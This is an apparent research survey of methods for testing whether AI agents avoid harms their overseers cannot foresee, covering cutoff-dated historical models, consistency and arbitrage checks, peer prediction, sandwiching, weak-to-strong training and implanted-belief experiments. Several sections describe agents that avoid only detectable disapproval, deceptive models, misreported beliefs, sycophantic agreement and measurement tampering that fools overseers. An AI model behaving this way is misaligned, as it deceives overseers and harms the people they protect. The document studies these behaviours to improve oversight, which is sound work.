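A model trained only on text written before a certain year cannot use knowledge of later events. He, Lv and colleagues built models of this kind to keep later information out of financial backtests. Other models have much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a third project, Ranke-4B, alongside Kocur's own Polish models.

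| Model | Last year of training text | Training text (billions of tokens, or word fragments) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 | 7.24 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 260 | 13 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Several versions, 1913 to 1946 | 80 | 4 billion |

The Ranke-4B team says in Broadstreet's *History LLMs* that historical models need explicitly enforced cutoffs and systematic checks for anachronism. One check measures surprise, meaning how improbable each piece of a text is according to the model. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise began to rise around the cutoffs of the historical models but stayed flat for a modern model.

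Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Under lenient marking, TypewriterLM answered correctly about 20.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.6% of those after it, while talkie did so for 53.3% and 0.9%. The rates after the cutoff suggest little leakage, but they should be compared with the rates before it. TypewriterLM failed on most of the earlier events too, so its training data could have covered many later events that it can't describe.

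Some leaks come from library cataloguing. Libraries may file a journal under the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can enter a collection meant to end in 1913. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this error. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Using modern AI in training can also introduce modern attitudes. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this inevitably shaped its behaviour. Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's training answers to words from period documents, but they warn that later social values may have leaked in undetected. In a test about harm, such attitudes could matter more than any stray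 fact, because they include a general suspicion of factory dust or new chemicals.

Surprise tests can miss later text in the training data that would ruin a harm test. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted to train a model on Chinese text from before 1840, and first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu rebuilt the collection and then searched it for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used. At least four books were probably from after 1840, and a medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the finished model detected this later text. Kocur found 13 scans from lending collections of modern editions in his pre-1918 material, none of which had been flagged by the catalogue's date field.

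### A harm test for a model from 1913

Researchers could ask TypewriterLM what will happen to people who work with asbestos, or what would happen if motorists burned leaded fuel, and check its answers against medical evidence from the next hundred years. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Luo and colleagues report none and leave retrospective forecasting to future work. Levine and colleagues have so far measured how surprising later events are to talkie, not whether it can forecast them.

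Asbestos and leaded petrol are less suitable test cases than they look, because a model may have read about their dangers. A British factory inspector had described the dangers of asbestos dust by 1898, so a 1913 model may have read a warning. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, so it is new to TypewriterLM, but talkie has probably read about the workers who died making the additive in 1924. A model that finds a correct warning in millions of pages is useful, but somebody had already foreseen the harm. Chlorofluorocarbons would be a better choice for talkie, because manufacturers introduced them as refrigerants around 1930 and scientists did not recognise the danger to the ozone layer until the 1970s.

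Testers could draw products at random from trade catalogues of the period and have toxicologists sort them into harmful and harmless using current knowledge. They should not start from a list of notorious hazards, because a model that calls everything dangerous would get a perfect score. Each harmful product needs a harmless control of the same date and use, such as cork insulation for asbestos, and the questions about the two products should be worded identically. A model that guessed would have about a 2% chance of rating the harmful product as riskier in 15 or more of 20 pairs.

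The testers would also have to search the training text for early warnings about each product and for pages about it from after the cutoff. They could count pairs with an early warning separately, since the model might only be repeating it. To see how much an undetected leak could help, they could train a second copy of the model with a few later pages about asbestos added. If those few pages greatly improve its answers about asbestos, a good score from the original model is weak evidence of foresight.

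A bad score may only mean that the model is weak. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 for knowledge, compared with 98.2 for the modern Gemini 3.7 Flash. Testers therefore need some questions about dangers that doctors already understood in 1913, such as the white phosphorus that destroyed match workers' jaws. A model that gets these wrong lacks the knowledge or ability needed for its other answers to be useful evidence.

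If a model passed, testers could then test its choices. They could have it buy insulation for a school in 1913, with asbestos slightly cheaper than cork and a panel that knows only what experts knew at the time. If the model chose cork, but switched to asbestos when the testers removed the facts behind its forecast, that would suggest the forecast affected its decision. Unlike the water panel, these testers would know that the harm was real.

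The test would still cover only harms that people eventually discovered, and the controls would be harmless only as far as anyone knows today. If cork had slowly damaged people's health without anyone ever noticing, a model that predicted this would lose a mark.

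## Consistency checks: tests that need no known answer

A tester can ask the agent several related questions about inhibitor B today and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose the agent gives B a 5% chance of seriously harming residents within five years and a 3% chance within ten. Any harm within five years is also a harm within ten, so the tester can tell, without knowing any water chemistry, that at least one of these numbers is wrong.

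*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing superhuman models this way. Each check pairs a known relation between questions with a rule that the true answers must follow. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, though the check does not show which. Answers that follow the rule could still all be wrong.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

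Fluri and colleagues started with chess because machines already played it better than any person, so nobody could tell whether Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, had judged a position correctly. But a position with no pawns and no castling rights should get the same evaluation when the board is rotated or reflected. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared the engine's evaluations across rotations and reflections. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.08%. In one case, a rotation changed White's estimated chance of winning from 1% to 71%.

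Giving the engine four times as much search reduced differences above 0.5 to about 0.01% of random positions. But they appeared in 0.4% of positions when an algorithm searched for contradictions. A model that passes thousands of random checks about harm could likewise fail much more often if somebody looked for its weak points.

They next asked two language models about future events and counted strong violations. For the negation rule, a violation was strong if the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

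| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A total that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never falls | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

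The legal test used the records of 1,560 real suspects. People disagree about who should get bail, but a longer criminal record should not improve a suspect's chances. In about 5% of cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused bail and then granted it when Fluri and colleagues made the record worse. A tester could run the same kind of test with inhibitors by adding a hazard to B and checking that the agent never becomes more willing to buy it.

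Newer models' consistency depends on whether testers ask related questions together or separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave three models 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every model broke almost every rule of probability more than half the time. When they asked the related questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B in one set. Separate chats are a better test of whether an agent has a settled estimate of harm, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit them.

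### Betting against a forecaster

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how serious each inconsistency is by the profit that a bettor could make from it without risk, which traders call arbitrage. A count of violations alone would not show this.

Suppose the agent gives a 5% chance that B will cause serious harm and a 90% chance that it will not. If these probabilities are the prices of two tickets, each of which pays a dollar if its statement is true, a bettor can buy both for 95 cents. Exactly one will pay out, so the bettor makes 5 cents whatever happens to the residents. If the probabilities added up to 105%, the bettor could make the same profit by selling both tickets.

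In a real market, prices would rise as the bettor bought more. The metric therefore assumes a trader who starts from the model's probabilities and adjusts the prices by a logarithmic rule. The score is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. If the model gives probability *p* to a statement and *q* to its opposite, the score is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

The score is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. A forecaster who gives two parties 50% and 60% chances of winning the same election scores about 0.01.

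| Chance of harm | Chance of no harm | Price of both tickets | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 95 cents | 0.003 | Pass |
| 5% | 90% | 95 cents | 0.009 | Narrow pass |
| 1% | 94% | 95 cents | 0.022 | Fail |

The same five-cent gap counts for more when one of the probabilities is close to zero, which is appropriate for rare harms. The agent in the last row puts the chance of harm at 1% in one answer and implies 6% in the other. In the water case, A is the better choice if the risk from B is above 3%, so this agent's decision could depend on which question it was asked.

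### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues applied ten rules to forecasters built on eight language models, using questions whose outcomes were already known. The more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation between the overall arbitrage score and the Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. Among the individual rules, scores on one about conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations with the Brier score, 0.92 and 0.71 respectively. Under this rule, a forecaster that gives a 30% chance that bacteria colonise the pipes and a 50% chance of harm if they do must give a 15% chance of both.

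Some of this correlation arises because better models do better at most things. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Some rules were poor guides to accuracy. On the news questions, the correlation for the negation rule was −0.36, so forecasters that followed it more closely were, if anything, less accurate.

Forcing a forecaster to be consistent did not reliably make it more accurate in a test by Paleka and colleagues. They had GPT-4o mini answer related questions, then adjusted its forecasts to remove the profit a bettor could make from inconsistencies between them. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules. A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate, since one that answers 50% to every question passes both the negation and the rewording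 checks.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. The researchers trained a small model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise all the answers together. This reduced inconsistency by 82–90% and the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%. The reasoning can help to show which of the contradictory answers to change. However, they trained the small model partly on known outcomes, which developers would not have for unforeseeable harms. When they instead asked a language model to reconcile the answers without this training, it removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

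### Comparing estimates with choices

The same method can test whether an agent's choices fit its own estimates of harm. A tester could measure how reluctant the agent is to use B by raising the price of A until the agent switches. If serious harm costs $100 million and the agent estimates a 20% risk for B and 1% for A, it should pay up to $19 million more for A. If facts about the pipes lower its estimate for B to 5%, it should pay up to $4 million more. An agent that switches to B when A costs $5 million more in both cases is not responding to the size of the risk, and may be reacting only to the mention of bacteria.

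The tester should observe this reluctance in the agent's choices rather than ask the agent about it. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the probabilities a language model gave for its own choices differed from those implied by what it chose.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates with their choices in four medical tasks. They asked a model for the probability of a disease in one chat and for a diagnosis in another. In nine of the 16 combinations of model and task, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Six were inconclusive, and one (Llama 4 Scout diagnosing children with fever) broke the pattern.

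In all 16 combinations, the model's decision also contained information about the true diagnosis that its stated probability lacked. The models therefore acted on more than they reported, though the difference was small for the strongest ones. The extra information looks like latent knowledge, but Yamin and colleagues needed the true diagnoses to show it was real. For an unforeseeable harm, a tester could check only whether the choices follow the stated estimates. Yamin and colleagues also say that an agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

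The agent's choice should also stay the same when a tester rewords the harm. "One city in five will suffer serious harm" and "four cities in five will escape serious harm" describe the same risk. If the agent gives the same estimate both times but rejects B only after reading the first version, it is reacting to the wording.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether rewording a decision changes what a model chooses. The decisions concerned kidney disease, a game with hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. They told the model to act if the probability was above a third, or that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it could accept a bet that won two points or lost one. All three versions call for the same decision. Weaker models applied different thresholds depending on the wording, but the strongest models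 mostly did not. For the best models, one stated probability also predicted the rest of their answers and decisions well. Capable models can therefore pass such checks in ordinary cases, where people understand what is at stake.

### Varying what the overseers can notice

A tester can separate harm avoidance from disapproval avoidance by changing what the agent believes about its overseers. In one version of the water task, the tester could tell the agent that a chemist on the panel will recognise any dangerous interaction, and in the other that nobody on the panel can recognise one, now or later. The tester would keep everything else the same and also run both versions with facts that make B safe.

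| Agent's estimate for B | Can the panel notice the harm? | Harm-avoiding agent | Disapproval-avoiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | Chooses A | Chooses A |
| 20% | No | Chooses A | Chooses B |
| 1% | Yes | Chooses B | Chooses B |
| 1% | No | Chooses B | Chooses B |

The two policies differ only in the second row. The rows with a 1% estimate are included to catch an agent that always chooses A. A harm-avoiding agent has reason to pay more extra for A in the version where nobody notices the contamination, because the contamination will go on for longer and hurt more people. If the agent will pay less in that version, that would count against harm aversion.

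Some published experiments vary oversight in related ways. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026), one prompt tells a model that people are logging every word and that it will be deleted if it agrees to harmful acts, while another tells it that nobody is watching. But the second prompt also calls the model unrestricted and says that its safety guardrails are off, so it might behave worse because it seems to have permission. In the water case, the overseers watch everything the agent does and still miss the harm. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses 1,500 prompts to test whether a model shifts its ethical judgement towards the user's stated view. That test changes what the overseer thinks, while the water test would change what the overseer can find out.

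The agent may not believe the tester's description of the panel. If a prompt describes a hazard and then says that nobody can notice it, the agent can infer that whoever wrote the prompt had noticed it. An agent that avoids disapproval could then suspect a test and choose A to please the tester. To make this less likely, testers could leave the hazard out of the prompt. They could collect realistic decisions in which the agent's own estimate of harm is much higher than the reviewers', and change only the description of the panel. The testers would not need to understand the harm, but they would have to rely on the agent to report its estimates honestly.

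### Agents that are consistently wrong

An agent could pass all these checks and still install B. Suppose it gives B a 1% chance of causing harm and a 99% chance of causing none, and chooses B whenever B is cheaper, however the tester words the question and whatever the tester says about the panel. Its answers and choices are consistent, but it may have failed to foresee the harm, or it may be a human simulator that answers and acts as the reviewers would.

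Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, makes the general point with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. A set of probabilities fits some coherent set of beliefs if and only if no bettor can make a guaranteed profit from it. A tester can therefore fully check for coherence without any labels. But Andrews stresses that a coherent agent could have both terrible beliefs and terrible goals.

Real people contradict themselves, so an agent that imitated them closely would fail some of the checks. Developers might then train the agent to stop contradicting itself. This could make the agent more honest, but it could also teach it to imitate a more careful person, who would still miss the harm from B. Passing the checks after that training would therefore be weaker evidence that the agent is honest.

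A failed check can be informative even when a pass is not. If the agent will pay $19 million extra to avoid B when the panel can notice the harm, but nothing when it cannot, then its caution depends on whether the harm can be detected. The tester can conclude this without knowing whether the 20% estimate was right.

### Ranking experts without knowing the answer

A tester who suspects that one model is consistently wrong can compare it with others. Economists developed peer prediction, which scores people's answers by how well they predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this method to language models.

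In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is four, because travelling around the large circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of three. Someone who knows this can often guess that other people will say three, but someone who says three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four. A person who knows no geometry could therefore rank the two by checking who better predicted the other's answer.

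In the water case, the agent might correctly predict that the reviewers will estimate 1% for B, while the reviewers fail to predict the agent's estimate of 20%. The agent would then rank above the reviewers. But an agent that made up its warnings at random would be just as hard to predict, so this simple method works only if everyone answers honestly.

To reward honesty, Qiu and colleagues add a third model, which they call the expert. It estimates how likely Bob is to give his answer, first without seeing Alice's answer and then after seeing it. Alice's score is

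ln P(Bob's answer, given Alice's answer) − ln P(Bob's answer).

If Alice's answer raises the probability from 30% to 60%, she scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A random answer doesn't help the expert. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives higher scores. A similar result holds approximately for large, diverse groups whose prior beliefs differ.

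The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but the retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. The questions covered 85 subjects, and they used the known answers only to measure the results. In other tests, models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

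The method works less well when only one participant has a piece of information. In the slides, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that if Alice knows she is the only one who has it, she has no incentive to report it. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 95% chance that another model will call B safe, and that model does. If the agent gave an honest warning about B that lowered the expert's estimate to 80%, it would score ln(0.80/0.95), or about −0.17. If it instead called B safe and raised the estimate to 97%, it would score about +0.02.

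Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that no participant can be sure of being the only one who knows something. They also hope this will make collusion harder, but they call the approach a heuristic and say they are not satisfied with it. A larger group could help if several independently trained models foresee the harm from B, but not if only the most capable one does.

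## Controlled experiments with a deliberately limited overseer

If only the most capable model foresees the harm from B, neither people nor a comparison with other models can settle whether it is right. In an experiment, researchers can arrange for somebody to know the truth. In the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, a non-expert supervises and an expert checks, so the researchers know answers that the overseer doesn't. They can therefore see what the model does in the cases that the overseer got wrong.

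Suppose toxicologists know that a third inhibitor, C, damages the kidneys. They could ask reviewers who don't know this to label hundreds of purchasing decisions, train an agent on the labels, and see whether it buys C. This would closely reproduce the real problem, because the reviewers would know as little about C as the city's panel knows about B, but the toxicologists could tell whether the agent chose correctly.

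### Sandwiching

Cotra, who helped set out the ELK problem, proposed a design of this kind in 2021 and called it sandwiching. (*Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the idea to Irving and Askell in 2019.) The model is better at the task than a group of novices and worse than a group of experts. The novices try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the final result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that has read more medical research than any doctor, along with much outdated research and amateur opinion.

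Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). One group answered specialist exam questions, and another answered questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to read. Both groups could question an AI assistant in any way they liked.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
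| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants invented their own ways to check the assistant's answers. Some asked about each possible answer in a fresh chat to see whether the assistant contradicted itself, and they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. But they also accepted false claims that sounded plausible. On 84 of the exam questions, their combined vote had the maximum possible confidence, 99%, but was wrong on about 16 of them. These confident mistakes are dangerous for oversight because people who are sure of an answer have no reason to check it further.

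Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which checks worked. This feedback made the test easier than the real problem. Participants also answered different questions with and without the assistant, so the scores do not measure how often the assistant prevented mistakes that participants would have made alone.

Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users guide a model on software they cannot fully specify or check, and an expert then compares the resulting document with what the users wanted. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) compare oversight methods by how much they favour honest models over deceptive ones, and try this measure on debates between models.

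*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers tasks that are beyond any single expert. The experts only need to rule out wrong answers. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that is wrong 30% of the time will pick the ruled-out answer 10% of the time. Testers can multiply that 10% by three to get the error rate without knowing any of the right answers. The method cannot help with B, because no expert can rule out the answer that B is safe.

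### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small language model. They trained the small model on true answers and had it label new examples, making its usual mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on these labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the true answers, which gives a ceiling for what the student could achieve. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

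PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

The student might learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would instead use what it already knew, and that the labels would mainly show it which task to do. On language tasks, including questions about ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, and nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for being confident in its answers. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is probably the task closest to judging an agent's conduct.

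PGR averages over all the supervisor's mistakes, and some are easier to correct than others. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 300 of 1,000 cases. Of these, 270 are scattered errors and 30 are harms it had no way of recognising. If the ceiling model makes no mistakes, and the student corrects all 270 scattered errors but copies the other 30, PGR is 270/300 = 0.9. The student would get this high score despite approving every hidden harm. Experimenters studying unforeseeable harms would need to report those 30 cases separately.

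By 2026, AI agents were searching for better training methods themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chatbot answers and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the labels and returned the PGR. They could therefore tell which of their ideas worked, but nobody could build such a server for harms that people cannot foresee.

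The agents' methods did not always carry over to other tasks. Wen and colleagues took two methods from chatbot answers and tried them on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, but the other failed on programming. Another of the agents' methods estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and shifts those labels towards the stronger model's own judgment. Developers would want roughly this for the water agent. But when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance rose by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they had not found a good way to elicit the model's judgment.

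### Successes that only look real

An overseer can also be wrong because the evidence is false, as when a thief fools the camera in the SmartVault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for testing this problem. In each, the experimenters know the truth, but the overseer has only measurements that may have been corrupted.

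| Examples | What the experimenters know | What the overseer can measure | Fake successes in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs about a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Shine, hardness and a printed description | 8% |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether the AI made the money | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | 13% |
| Texts rewritten by rules | Whether the text met a certain condition | Three features of the rewritten text | 2% |
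| Computer functions | Whether the function is correct | Between 5 and 10 test cases | 4.5% |

In one of the vault programs, the robber's code removes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness. Other lines have already replaced the functions that report the vault's shine and its description. All three measurements therefore indicate a diamond.

A detector can learn from a small set of simple examples without tampering and from a larger set in which any success may be fake. Roger and colleagues then show it a real success and a fake one, both chosen at random, and count how often it scores the real one higher, which would happen half the time by guessing.

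The most successful method on the stories and the rewritten texts starts from cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering. It trains a probe to recognise what is unusual about the model's internal state in those cases, then applies the probe to cases where every measurement looks good. This beat simpler methods but fell well short of a detector trained on the truth. On computer functions, the simple methods worked better, but no method came close to a detector trained on the truth. On the stories, a probe trained only on the simple examples did worse than guessing, so what it learned from cases that people could check was misleading in cases that they could not.

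A harm from B would resemble a fake success if the city's lead tests and hospital figures all stayed normal. But they would stay normal because they covered the wrong things, not because anyone had tampered with them, so there might be no contradictions for a probe to learn from.

### From cases people can judge to cases they cannot

Developers could throw out the doubtful labels, train only on cases that overseers judge well, and hope that the model applies the same standard elsewhere. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested this kind of generalization in reward models, which judge which of two answers follows an instruction better. For each of 69 pairs of datasets, they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other.

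A model trained on Python programming judged 84% of US history questions correctly, but other tests show that it had probably not learned to judge whether an answer follows instructions. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name a barking animal without using capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. After training on ordinary instructions, the models often preferred the answer that broke the instruction when there was a reward for it. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models tend to favour answers that resemble what people write on the internet. On average, their main model chose the right answer in 66% of test cases, and in 70% it agreed with a simple rule that picks whichever answer is more probable as text.

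The water agent could make a similar mistake. After training on familiar hazards, it might have learned to choose as a careful engineer would, and a careful engineer sees nothing wrong with B.

For a harder benchmark, Clymer and colleagues picked 15 pairs on which ordinary training generalised badly. They measure how much a training method helps by

(*S* − *Z*) / *T*,

where *S* is the model's accuracy after training on the other dataset, *Z* is its accuracy without training, and *T* is the best accuracy it reaches with examples from the test task itself. With accuracies of 60%, 50% and 80%, the result is 12.5%. The best of the methods they tried averaged 12%, when about 48% was possible, and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 4%. Even the best method was close to guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 pairs. Larger models did no better on the pairs designed to expose particular mistakes, so this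 problem may not disappear as models improve.

### Better-informed overseers

The simulated outcomes in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues directly address the overseer's ignorance. They explain the benefit using two ways to value a choice. Let *U*(*s*) be the utility a person can expect if the world is in state *s*. The foresight value is the average of *U*(*s*) weighted by the person's own beliefs about *s*, which the conversation with the AI may have distorted. The hindsight value is the same average weighted by the probabilities in the AI's world model, which developers can keep separate from the conversation.

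In the water case, the reviewers' 1% estimate for both inhibitors gives a foresight value of −$13 million for A and −$11 million for B, so training on foresight value would favour B. With the agent's 20% estimate for B, the hindsight value is −$30 million for B and still −$13 million for A, so training on hindsight value would favour A. The −$30 million still depends on the agent's own forecast, however.

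In the shopping experiment, the experimenters could check purchases independently because they knew each product's real features and the shoppers did not. A purchase scored −1 if it failed to meet the shopper's needs. Otherwise, its score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. Shoppers averaged 0.43 with the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings and −0.16 with the one trained on immediate ratings. This is good evidence that hindsight corrects labels when the simulation is right. In training, another language model simulated both the shoppers and the outcomes, and simulating whether a television has the right resolution is much easier than simulating ten years of pipe chemistry.

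### Telling the model about the overseer's flaws

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) leaves the labels flawed but describes the evaluator, including its flaws, in each training prompt. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data, in the hope that the model will do what such an evaluator would want.

In one experiment, a model was given an addition problem and a user's answer, which it had to label correct or incorrect. For a wrong answer, the model earned 1 point for labeling it incorrect and *s* points for agreeing with the user, where *s* is the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so agreeing with a wrong answer sometimes earned more points than rejecting it. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero. Harris and colleagues ran each kind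 of training nine times, changing only the random seed.

| Description of the evaluator in training | Wrong answers accepted (mean ± standard deviation) | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 ± 2.3% | 51.5 ± 2.8% |
| Shuffled, so that it does not match the reward | 47.6 ± 5.0% | 48.4 ± 5.6% |
| Correct | 21.6 ± 15.8% | 73.8 ± 19.3% |

When the descriptions were correct, six of the nine models learned to follow them and three kept agreeing with users, a difference the averages don't show. A developer who trains one model this way would therefore face roughly a one-in-three chance of failure. Harris and colleagues could tell which models had failed because they could do the addition themselves. If the water agent bought B, its developers could not tell whether the training had failed or B was safe.

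Another experiment trained models on politically slanted answers, with or without labels naming the slant, and then asked them for unbiased answers. Models trained with the labels were even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for those trained without them. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

To use this method for unforeseeable harms, developers could describe each panel of reviewers by how much chemistry it knows, and then ask the agent to act for a panel that foresees everything. In the addition task, the model only had to continue a numerical scale from 0.5 down to 0. A panel with perfect foresight is much further from any real panel, and the agent might instead act for one slightly better than the best it had seen. The Alignment Research Center raised the same objection to training a reporter on a series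 of better judges.

### Giving a model private knowledge

In most of these experiments, the model may have read the hidden answer somewhere. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a fact and training a model to believe it. The model then has knowledge that the overseer lacks, and the experimenters know exactly what that knowledge is.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models believe such facts. In the method that worked best, synthetic document fine-tuning, an AI writes news articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the invented fact as true. The model being tested then trains on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One model learned this way that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F.

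A model may repeat a fact without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models acted on the implanted facts in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Models trained on the documents generally did. They also tended to keep their beliefs when the experimenters told them they had been trained on something false, or had another model argue against them for four rounds. Models that had only read the fact in a prompt often gave it up.

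The method was less reliable for facts that contradict basic science, such as a different law of gravity. A stricter test used probes to look for any consistent difference between the model's internal states for implanted falsehoods and true statements. The probes could not detect the most plausible falsehoods, mainly invented recent events, but did detect technical ones, such as a false claim about how Roman concrete repairs itself. An invented fact about pipe chemistry might fall into the technical group. However, Slocum and colleagues note that the model may represent a fact differently without disbelieving it.

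### A test with an invented hazard

With implanted facts, experimenters could give the water agent a reason to avoid B that no reviewer has.

1. They invent a reaction between B, a pipe alloy and a common bacterium. Some documents describe the reaction and the compound it releases. Others, which never mention B, report that the compound damages the kidneys.
2. They train one copy of the agent on these documents. A control copy gets the same documents, except that the compound is harmless.
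3. They check what each copy believes by asking for related estimates, such as the number of kidney patients in a city that uses B.
4. Each copy buys an inhibitor for a city whose pipes contain the alloy. B is $2 million cheaper, and the reviewers know nothing about the reaction.

| Agent's policy | Copy that believes in the hazard | Control copy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-avoiding | Buys A | Buys B |
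| Disapproval-avoiding | Buys B | Buys B |
| Avoids anything unfamiliar | Buys A | Buys A |

The prompt never mentions the hazard, so it does not give the test away. Splitting the fact between documents also matters. The documents look like published text, so an agent that had read an article on the dangers of B would expect reviewers to have read it too, or to read it later. An agent that must itself connect the reaction with the kidney damage has better reason to think nobody else has.

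Experimenters would have to allow for copies that never came to believe in the hazard. Suppose they repeat the test with 50 invented hazards, and that A is the choice of 70% of the copies trained on a hazard and 10% of the controls. If the questions in step 3 show that only 75% of the hazard copies believe in the danger, and the rest act like controls, then the share *x* of believers that buy A satisfies

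0.75*x* + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70,

so *x* is 90%. Without the belief check, the experimenters would underestimate how many believers avoid the harm.

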